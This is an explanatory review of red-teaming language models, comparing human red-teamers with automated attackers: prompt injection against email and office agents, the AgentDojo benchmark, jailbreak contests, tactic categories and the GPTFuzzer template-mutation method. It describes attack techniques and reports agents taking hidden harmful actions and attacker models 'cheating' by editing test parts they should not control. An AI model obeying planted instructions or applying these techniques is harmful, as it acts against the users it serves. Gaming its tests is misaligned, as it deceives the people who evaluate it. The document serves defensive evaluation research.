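# Combining human red-teaming with automated attackers: seed attacks, mutation tools and trained attacker models

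## What human and automated red-teaming each do

Red-teaming means attacking a system under agreed rules to find its failures before others do. The term dates from the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. The computer security field adopted the term, and later so did companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces this history and compares six published exercises, which differed in their purpose, who the attackers were, and how much time, computing power and access they had.

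At first people wrote the test cases for language models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used another language model to write them. This model wrote opening questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) marked the offensive answers. The question-writer produced half a million distinct questions from a one-line prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that worked. Its success rate passed 40%, but its questions became less varied, a problem called mode collapse. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible had proved effective.

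About 36% of the questions from paid human adversaries were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained question-writing model and at most 19% of those from the trained one. Perez and colleagues took this to suggest that people and models find different failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar division of labour, in which automated attackers produce examples in bulk but often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail.

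### A planted instruction in an email

Suppose an office worker asks an AI email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a gardening newsletter from a stranger, and a sentence in the middle asks the assistant to add a calendar entry about buying tulip bulbs. If the assistant adds the entry instead of treating the sentence as text to summarise, the stranger has used it to act with the worker's permissions. The calendar entry is harmless, but an instruction to forward the whole inbox could arrive the same way.

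The assistant is an agent, a language model with tools that let it act. Its weakness is how the model receives input. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched email all reach the model as one continuous sequence of text. Only markers show where each part begins, and nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate.

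The stranger's sentence is a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for a third party. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreaker types the whole prompt and reads the answer, whereas an injector controls one passage in one email and may never learn the result. The victims usually differ too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public, and injections at a particular user's data, files or accounts. "Direct" prompt injection, a term used in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attacker model trained at OpenAI, falls between the two. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but is trying to override instructions from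 the developer of an application.

### AgentDojo

To measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions, researchers need many scenarios like the tulip email and a reliable way to tell what happened in each. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a public test bed for this. It simulates an office suite (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting contains invented data, with placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have put text. Each scenario combines a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an injection task, such as sending a stranger a link. The designers paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which produced 629 scenarios from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks.

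When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the email went out or the money moved. The designers preferred this to a language model as judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. AgentDojo yields three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present;
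- utility under attack, the share of scenarios in which it completes the user's task without any side effect of the attacker's making;
- the targeted attack success rate (ASR), the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal came about.

The first two matter because an agent that did nothing at all would have a perfect security record.

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the test bed for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists 14 injection tasks for the office suite, up from six in the 2024 original. By those counts, the office suite supplies about 59% of the scenarios in the four settings, up from 38%, so it counts for more in an average attack success rate (ASR) from the newer version. The average also counts sending a harmless email and running a malicious program equally. For that reason, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's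 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends separate figures for each injection task.

### Propose, score, select, update

A person who wanted the tulip entry to appear would try a sentence, see what the assistant did, keep whatever seemed to help and try again. Nasr and colleagues argue that most successful attacks on language models follow this loop, whether a person or a program runs it, and they divide it into four steps.

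| Step | Person | Mutation tool | Technique engine | Trained attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes an attack from experience, or edits an earlier one | Rephrases, merges or otherwise alters a seed attack | Writes an attack for each entry in a hand-built list of techniques | Generates attacks from its current weights |
| Score | Watches the target's actions and the result of the check | Takes a number from a program or a judge model | Takes the result of the check, often with a judge's comments | Receives a reward computed from the target's behaviour |
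| Select | Picks the attempts worth pursuing | Keeps the high scorers in a pool | Records the techniques that worked and picks failures to rework | Gives more weight to attempts with high reward |
| Update | Forms a new idea of the target's weak points | Refills the pool and picks the next texts to alter | Rewrites a failed attack within the same technique | Adjusts its weights, so that similar attacks become likelier |

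The last row matters most for what each attacker can do next. After a thousand rounds, a mutation tool has a better pool of texts, but the program that alters them may not have changed. A technique engine has better wording for each technique on its list, but the list is the same. A trained attacker has different weights, and it carries whatever they encode to the next target. A person can drop the whole approach after one odd reply, but gets through far fewer rounds.

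In practice the columns overlap. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues is a mutation tool that uses a language model to write each new attempt from a selection of past attempts and their feedback. Their trained attacker makes five attempts in a row on a scenario, receiving the response and score after each one, and training adjusts its weights only after many of these sessions. All the automated columns also involve human work, since people wrote the seed attacks, drew up the list or decided what earns a reward.

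### What the attacker may see, change and try

How the loop runs depends on the threat model, which defines what the attacker can see, what it can change and how many attempts it gets.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and, depending on the level, receives either the output text with its probabilities or the text alone. Hofer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows what task the user will set. The sender of the gardening newsletter, for example, does not know whether the worker will ask for a summary, a search or a reply.

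Published tests differ in what they assume the attacker can know and do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker built on AgentDojo, assumes someone in much the same position as the newsletter's sender. This attacker plants a text, does not know the user's request or the defence in place, and learns only how many times the text succeeded. For example, a person who diverts payments to his own account can count the payments that arrive, but not the attempts that failed. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a technique engine, gives its attacker the user's task and, after every attempt, the agent's tool calls and replies. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but often give it the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text, which the sender of an email would not see.

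The number of attempts can matter as much as the attacker's access. CAISI ran five injection tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured an average success rate of 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. Some rise is expected, because if each of k independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

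### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a text that a tester uses unchanged on every target. An adaptive attacker alters its attacks in response to the target or its defence. AgentDojo is designed for others to add adaptive attacks, but it also includes ready-made strings, and Ma and colleagues complain that most defences have been tested only against fixed strings like these. A filter can do well against such strings by recognising their wording. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker achieved an attack success rate of 28.0% against the same agent with PIGuard in place.

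Human red-teamers can adapt attacks to a specific model without automation. For its 2025 post, CAISI brought in red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, who developed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. The model dates from October 2024, so the 81% doesn't show how vulnerable current systems are, but the gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about scores from static attacks in general. Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern more broadly. They broke twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

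### Coverage, attainability and reliable evaluation

A high attack success rate from an adaptive attacker does not show how many kinds of weakness the attacker found, whether anyone outside the laboratory could do the same, or whether the successes were real.

Coverage is the share of known techniques that a test tried or, in a stricter sense, the share that produced at least one success. A technique here is a distinct way of constructing an attack, not a new wording of an old one. The question-writing model trained by Perez and colleagues scored high on success but would have scored low on coverage. Damianakis and Psounis explain that coverage matters for defence because an attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that misses the target's weakest point makes the target look stronger than it is. Coverage can conflict with attainability, because spreading a fixed budget over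 every technique leaves few attempts for each, and a technique that would have worked on the thirtieth attempt is recorded as a failure.

Attainability has two sides, and the first is whether the test attacker can find an attack that exists. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated methods on AgentDojo against the same small open model, Qwen3-4B. GCG, which uses white-box access to swap individual fragments of text, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 24.1%. TAP, in which an attacker model writes attempts and branches out from the promising ones, reached 45.2% with only black-box access. A tester using only GCG would therefore have reported about half the ASR that TAP achieved. TAP also has a limitation, which is that attacker models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks.

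It also matters whether a real attacker could do what the test attacker did. Wallace and colleagues warn that attacker models "cheat" by editing parts of a test that no outsider could touch, such as the format of a search tool when the attacker should control only a web page. Their training gives such attacks no reward. Damianakis and Psounis concede that their own attacker knows more than a real one usually would, and that in practice each failed attempt risks detection. They say that their figures are neither an estimate of the real-world risk nor an upper bound on it. A generous threat model does not make an attacker skilful, and a clever person with less access may still succeed where the program failed. Giving an attacker more attempts and richer feedback can also make the evaluation less reliable, because it helps the attacker find flaws in the judge as well as real weaknesses in the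 target.

An evaluation is reliable if the attacks it reports as successful did succeed and the figures it compares measure the same thing. Perez and colleagues caution that a poor classifier will flag harmless replies and, worse, miss whole types of failure. Nasr and colleagues found that model-based judges can be manipulated, and checked their successful attacks by hand. Program checks like AgentDojo's are harder to fool, but they can reduce coverage because they suit only goals whose results a program can detect.

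They also don't make figures from different laboratories comparable. Inspect Evals lists its own results next to those of the original AgentDojo leaderboard for the same attack. The two ASRs are close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 8.5% and 7.3%, but for the same release of GPT-4o they are 31.4% and 47.7%. The Inspect version uses its own code to run the agent and a fixed version of the tasks. The 16-point gap for GPT-4o is larger than many of the differences that papers report between rival attackers.

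## Human attackers and automated attackers on the same targets

Researchers have directly compared people with automated attackers several times since 2024 by giving both the same targets, and people have usually done better. Giving both the same access, time and number of attempts is much harder, and much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in those conditions.

### Jailbreaks by hired red-teamers

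*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers. The researchers tested four defences that had held up well against automated jailbreaks, all built on the small open model Llama 3 8B. They hired experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release.

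The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each red-teamer had an ordinary chat window and at most 30 minutes per request. If the first only partly succeeded, a second tried without seeing the earlier conversation, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the jailbreaks that the human reviewers had approved, which removed about 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence. They also ran six published automated attacks with default settings and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

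| Defence | Requests broken by people | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (its developers' own tests, under possibly different settings) |

Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior. Their red-teamers could hold a conversation and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, whereas every automated attack had a single turn. However, two of the automated attacks could read the model's weights. The people had a time limit, the programs had a limit on computing steps, and the people cost orders of magnitude more. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, so a large part of the gap may be due to the conversation rather than the human attacker.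 The study had no group of people restricted to one turn, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

The team published the successful attempts as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. They removed the models' replies and the most sensitive material, but kept the red-teamers' notes and the time each jailbreak took. Each conversation has one of seven labels, which Scale AI's staff had developed over dozens of commercial projects:

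- Direct Request: asking for the harmful content outright;
- Echoing: asking the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement;
- Hidden Intention Streamline: a series of turns that look harmless one at a time;
- Injection: supplying a specific input designed to produce a particular response;
- Obfuscation: burying the request among harmless symbols, synonyms or data;
- Output Format: asking for the answer in a particular style or format;
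- Request Framing: giving the request a context, such as fiction or an emergency.

A red-teamer who combined several tactics had to choose the dominant one as the label. The labels therefore show which tactics people relied on most but not which ones they combined, so a program that learned only from the labels would miss the combinations.

### New attacks on an old test set

In a study published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, newly written injections raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% with AgentDojo's ready-made attacks to 81%. People wrote both sets of attacks, and the study didn't include an automated attacker. The increase therefore measures how much it helps to write attacks for a specific target, not whether people outperform automated attackers.

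CAISI staff also found that AgentDojo had no injection tasks for several serious risks, so they added tasks that try to make the agent run a program from an unknown address, send out a user's files in bulk, or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user is meeting. The agent frequently complied in all three areas. An automated attacker that works from a fixed set of goals can't find failures outside that set, however good its wording becomes.

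### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, put people and automated attackers to work on a much wider set of defences. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve, which fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end, and RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt.
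- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) look for attacks in the text going in or out.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times.

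The team used four families of attack against these defences: gradient methods such as GCG, reinforcement learning, search by mutation, and human attackers. They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence rather than running all four on every one, so the paper doesn't rank the families. RPO was the only defence they tested with the gradient method, which reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The team used both search and human attackers on the eight defences it tested on AgentDojo.

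The Circuit Breakers defence appears as RR in the older Scale AI results from Li and colleagues. In 2024, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of the HarmBench requests against it, and human attackers succeeded on 51.7%. A year later, a trained attacker model reached 100% on the same benchmark. It had far more generous conditions, with 32 sessions of five attempts per request, a score based partly on the target's output probabilities, and access to the methods section of the defence's own paper. Even so, the defence had not become weaker in the meantime, and the low 2024 figure mostly reflected the weakness of the automated attacks used then.

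Nasr and colleagues report detailed results for automated search and human attackers on five of the AgentDojo defences. The search columns give the share of scenarios that the search broke within 800 queries, with the median number of queries to the first success in brackets. The last column gives the share of human submissions that succeeded, as a range across six target models.

| Defence | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | People's submissions |
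|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 47% (73.5) | 0.4–43.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (14) | 69% (38) | 0.2–12.0% |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 81% (81) | 0.0–32.5% |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 75% (45) | 1.0–23.8% |
| MELON | 89% (20) | 71% (110) | 0.0–2.4% |

The columns measure different things, so the search's higher figures don't show that it is much better than people. A scenario counts as a success for the search if any one of hundreds of queries works, whereas every failed submission by a beginner lowers the human figure. A search that first succeeds on its fourteenth query has by then a success rate of about 7% per query, which is well within the human range. The human figures also come from only one scenario per defence, while the search figures come from up to 80.

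The information that a defence reveals also matters. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, yet the search broke 71% of scenarios with it in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the 28.0% that Ma and colleagues' attacker managed from success counts alone. The target models and scenarios differ, but the search also received the filter's confidence score after every attempt.

### People and search on 29 scenarios

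For a fairer comparison, the team used the 29 scenarios that both the search and the human competition had covered, and counted a scenario as broken by people if any participant succeeded. People broke all 29, while the search broke 69% with a budget of 800 queries. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

That result compares a crowd with a single run. Up to about 500 people independently attempted each scenario, while the search started only once, and the researchers expect that several restarts would improve it considerably because its runs vary so much. They therefore also looked at the three participants who had attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. People chose how much effort to spend on each scenario. The comparison supports the claim that a crowd finds attacks that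 one run of a program misses. It is weak evidence that a skilled individual beats the program, and no evidence that a typical individual does.

Nasr and colleagues state that people defeated every challenge, but they list human success rates of 0.0% against GPT-5 in a travel scenario, both with and without a defence. Both can be true only if those rates were rounded down from less than 0.05%, which is less than one success in 2,000 submissions.

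*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different platform, suggests the opposite. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges run by the security company Dreadnode, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5% of their cases, and users who typed everything by hand solved 47.6%.

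The automation was mostly people's own scripts, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases the user had also worked by hand. The way sessions were sorted also favours automation. The initial rules labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. People who can write a script and are willing to send a thousand requests probably also know more about attacks. Mulla and colleagues therefore measured something closer to the advantage of a persistent person with a script over a casual person without one.

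### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these data sets that covers prompt injection and also tests whether the attack stays hidden. The data come from a three-week contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan, the company that ran it, hosts public red-teaming competitions and also makes Shade, an automated attacker used by model developers.

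Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant filled in one passage of an email, file or web page. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action the agent had to take. To win, they had to make the agent take that action without the user noticing. In one example, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and then omits that email from the inbox summary it gives the user.

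Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. The organisers took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

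Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The success rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Tool-using agents were the easiest to attack overall (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). General ability, measured by a test of hard science questions, had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack.

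These percentages are low partly because of how the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The ASR divides successes by all attempts, which gives about 3.2% across the contest, while dividing by submissions alone would give 12.8%. The concealment rule also lowers the percentages. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and roughly half of those also passed the second judge. Only about a quarter of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 passed, so the rule makes the difference between the two models look larger than it would if only harmful actions were counted.

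For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, the number of scenarios in which participants broke it is at least as informative as the success rate per attempt. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), even though only one attempt in 200 succeeded. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, but participants may not have kept finding new techniques, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a successful text again if one word had changed.

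Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. But a more skilled or persistent attacker could still exceed those rates. Wallace and colleagues later replaced the human-written attacks in the arena's scenarios with attacks written by GPT-Red and report a higher average attack success rate, though they add that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general.

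Gray Swan now repeats the contest with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, along with a bug bounty on agents in production. Large differences between developers persist on other tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives prompt injection success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

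### How far winning attacks carried over

After the contest, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

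Dziemian and colleagues take this to mean that attacks on well-defended models exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak ones rely on simpler tricks. Another possible reason is that participants could switch between models freely, so an attack that finally beat Opus 4.5 may have started as one that already worked on another model. The organisers acknowledge that reusing attacks this way could inflate the transfer rates. The sample of forty-four attacks is also small.

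Across all the attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Some of these successes were repeats, because the set included attacks that had already beaten each target. By the organisers' figures, at least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on it again when re-run, which would account for about a third of the roughly 67 successes against it. Many attacks on other models failed when re-run on the model they had originally beaten. A single success in a contest is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and testers would benefit from re-running attacks before using them as seeds.

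A tester with little money gets more from human attackers by having them work on the most resistant model. The attacks they find there also work on the other models, whereas easy successes against a weak model are little evidence of what will work on a strong one.

### What people added

The red-teamers' notes in the Scale AI study show most clearly how people adapt. Several noticed that RR produced gibberish once certain words came up, worked out which words triggered it, and set up substitutes for them in the conversation before asking for anything harmful. One had relied on a game of reversed meanings against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and switched to asking for a particular tone of voice. In both cases, the red-teamers formed a theory of how the defence worked and dropped an approach that no longer fitted. The automated attacks in that study could improve a text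 but had no way to form such a theory.

People in the arena came up with ideas they could reuse widely. The most successful family of near-identical attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. It contained 63 successful attacks, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and came entirely from one participant. Each of the next three families also came from a single participant. But most of what people tried was less original. Two of the three strategies with the highest success rates were familiar forms of pressure, such as promises of reward and threats of punishment.

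The search attack of Nasr and colleagues also tried a wide range of disguises, encodings and formats, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among them. Its results against MELON suggest that it was sometimes limited more by missing information than by its ability to devise attacks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, it broke 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence. When the researchers gave it a full description of MELON, it soon found that an injection could behave differently in the two runs, and its ASR rose to 95%. People can thus pass their understanding of a defence to a program by writing a few pages of text.

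People also decided what counted as a success. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to count replies to the automated attacks as successes even when they answered only part of a harmful request or were unrelated to it, so a human reviewer had to confirm each one.

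### Prizes, entrants and rules

A competition's rules influence which attacks participants submit. Nasr and colleagues ran 40 challenges with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (short fragments of text). The shortest successful attack on each challenge also earned $200, which anyone could take over by submitting a shorter one. These rules encouraged participants to keep refining an attack after it had worked, but discouraged long, elaborate attacks, which a real attacker has no reason to avoid.

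The scoring may explain why, in many cases, people had more success against a defended challenge than against its undefended version. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. For PromptGuard the rates were 9.3% and 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to have made the agent more than twice as easy to attack. More probably, the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill, or had learned from one before trying the other, or kept resubmitting shortened versions of something that worked. Any of these would make the share of successful submissions a poor measure of a defence.

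Entrants also choose where to spend their time. In the arena, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and anyone could leave a frustrating scenario for an easier one. The organisers tried to limit this by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a random default model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the organisers found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the ASR. That makes the ranking of the models more believable than the exact percentages. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests particularly for models that already resist known static attacks.

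Money is only part of the incentive. Gray Swan (2025) paid out $171,800 in an earlier contest on 22 models, which produced 62,000 successes from 1.8 million attempts. One of the leading entrants had 924 successes, and Gray Swan later hired him as a red-team engineer. The prize money was less than $3 per success, and less than $5 in the arena. Contests are this cheap per success because most participants are unpaid, which also means the organisers can't direct them to the scenarios that need more attention.

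In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experts about $20,000 in total for 144 hours of work, or roughly $139 an hour, to attack a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They also ran a trained attacker and a language-model agent that refined its own attacks. They then pooled the attacks that people and programs had found on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and replayed each one against every target. At least one attack from the pool succeeded in 83.3% of the cases against GPT-5.4 mini without the defence and in 31.0% with it. Pooling tests the defence more strictly than any one attacker would alone, but it doesn't show whether people or programs attack better.

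## Human-written templates mutated by a fuzzer: GPTFuzzer and its successors

Mutation tools, which produce variants of existing attacks, take their method from software testing, where it goes by the name of fuzzing.

### Fuzzing ordinary software

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes, which point to bugs. It starts from seeds, which are valid inputs such as an ordinary image file. It picks a seed, mutates it by changing, deleting or inserting some data, and runs the program on the result. If the program doesn't crash but executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its pool of seeds and can mutate it again later. Keeping these inputs lets changes accumulate, and a long series of changes may reach a bug deep inside the program that a single change rarely would.

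*Protocol Prying* (2026) describes a fuzzer for AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices. The researchers extracted 162 seeds from recordings of legitimate transfers. In early versions, the receiving device accepted fewer than 5% of the mutated inputs. A later version mutated the data before compressing it, among other changes. Acceptance rose above 90%, and the fuzzer exercised about 950 distinct jumps between blocks of code, up from 120.

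A language model doesn't crash when a jailbreak works, so a fuzzer for language models needs a judge to read the replies. The model also runs much the same code for every prompt, so measuring newly reached code can't show whether an attack differs from earlier ones. A simple fuzzer therefore keeps any attack that works, whether or not it is new. It also can't try every mutation, because the number of possible mutations grows exponentially with each step, as *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) points out. Five operators applied ten times give nearly ten million sequences from a single seed.

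### How GPTFuzzer works

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to jailbreaks. They had found that a jailbreak for one version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, failed on an updated version but worked on both once they added some text at the beginning. The update had stopped the known wording without removing the weakness, and a fuzzer could search for such changes to the prompt automatically.

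GPTFuzzer's seeds were 77 templates that people had published online. A template is a jailbreak with a gap where a tester can insert any harmful question. The team left out templates tied to one question and condensed multi-turn ones into a single message. Condensing them made testing simpler but removed the back-and-forth that most of the successful human jailbreaks in the Scale AI study relied on.

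GPTFuzzer first has to decide which template to mutate. A standard rule from earlier fuzzers gives each template the score

r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how much to favour neglected templates. Take c = 0.5 after 100 rounds. A template with an average reward of 0.6 after 20 picks scores about 0.93, while one with an average of 0.3 after a single pick scores about 1.37, so the fuzzer tries the less familiar one.

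This rule can still get stuck on one successful template and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates as a family tree, with each variant below its parent. Their rule, MCTS-Explore, starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, but at each step it may stop and pick an older template instead. It also reduces the reward for successes far down the tree, which sends the search back to other families. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the best template found with MCTS-Explore worked on 60 of 100 questions, compared with 55 for the standard rule and 37 for random selection.

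ChatGPT then rewrites the chosen template with one of five mutation operators:

- Generate writes a new scenario in a similar style;
- Crossover merges two templates;
- Expand adds material at the beginning;
- Shorten condenses the template;
- Rephrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning.

Feedback affects which templates GPTFuzzer keeps and picks, whereas some later tools also learn which tactic to apply.

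To build a judge, the team labelled 7,700 ChatGPT replies by hand and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of them. A reply counted as a jailbreak if it contained the forbidden content, even with a warning attached. On the remaining replies, the judge was 96% accurate and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 was 92% accurate and took 87 minutes. The test replies answered new questions but came from the same templates and model as the training data, so accuracy may be lower for mutated templates and other target models.

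When GPTFuzzer works on a single question, a variant joins the pool if it succeeds on that question, but when it works on 100 questions at once, a variant needs only one success. The judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless replies in its test. If such errors were independent, a template that failed on all 100 questions would still have about a 94% chance of joining the pool. The real chance is probably lower, because flat refusals are easy to recognise, but the pool may still contain many templates that never worked, which the selection rule would then have to filter out.

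### Strong seeds and weak seeds

Together, the 77 unmodified human templates got ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, another small open model, to answer all 100 questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every template on 46 of the questions, and 47 of the templates never worked on it. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer against Llama-2-7B-Chat in two experiments, using four different starting pools. One experiment allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 resistant questions. The other allowed 50,000 queries in total, enough to test 500 templates on all 100 questions.

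| Starting pool | Resistant questions broken | Average queries per question | Questions broken by the best template | Questions broken by the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

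With 500 queries per question, starting from the failed templates took 16 times as many queries as starting from the best five and produced no jailbreak for more than half of the questions. With the larger budget, the difference almost disappeared. In this case, then, poor seeds mainly increased the number of attempts needed, which matters most to an attacker who can make only a few.

A template that fails still contains jailbreak methods that a person devised, though. On Vicuna, only one template had failed on every question. Starting from that template alone, GPTFuzzer produced a best template that worked on about 40% of questions, and its best five together worked on more than 65%. The team never ran the fuzzer without human seeds, so these experiments can't show how much the human-written material contributed overall.

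Successful variants also make good seeds. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) reports rerunning GPTFuzzer on the same Llama model, once with the original 77 templates and once with 48 from its own earlier successes. The 48 gave a higher success rate with fewer queries.

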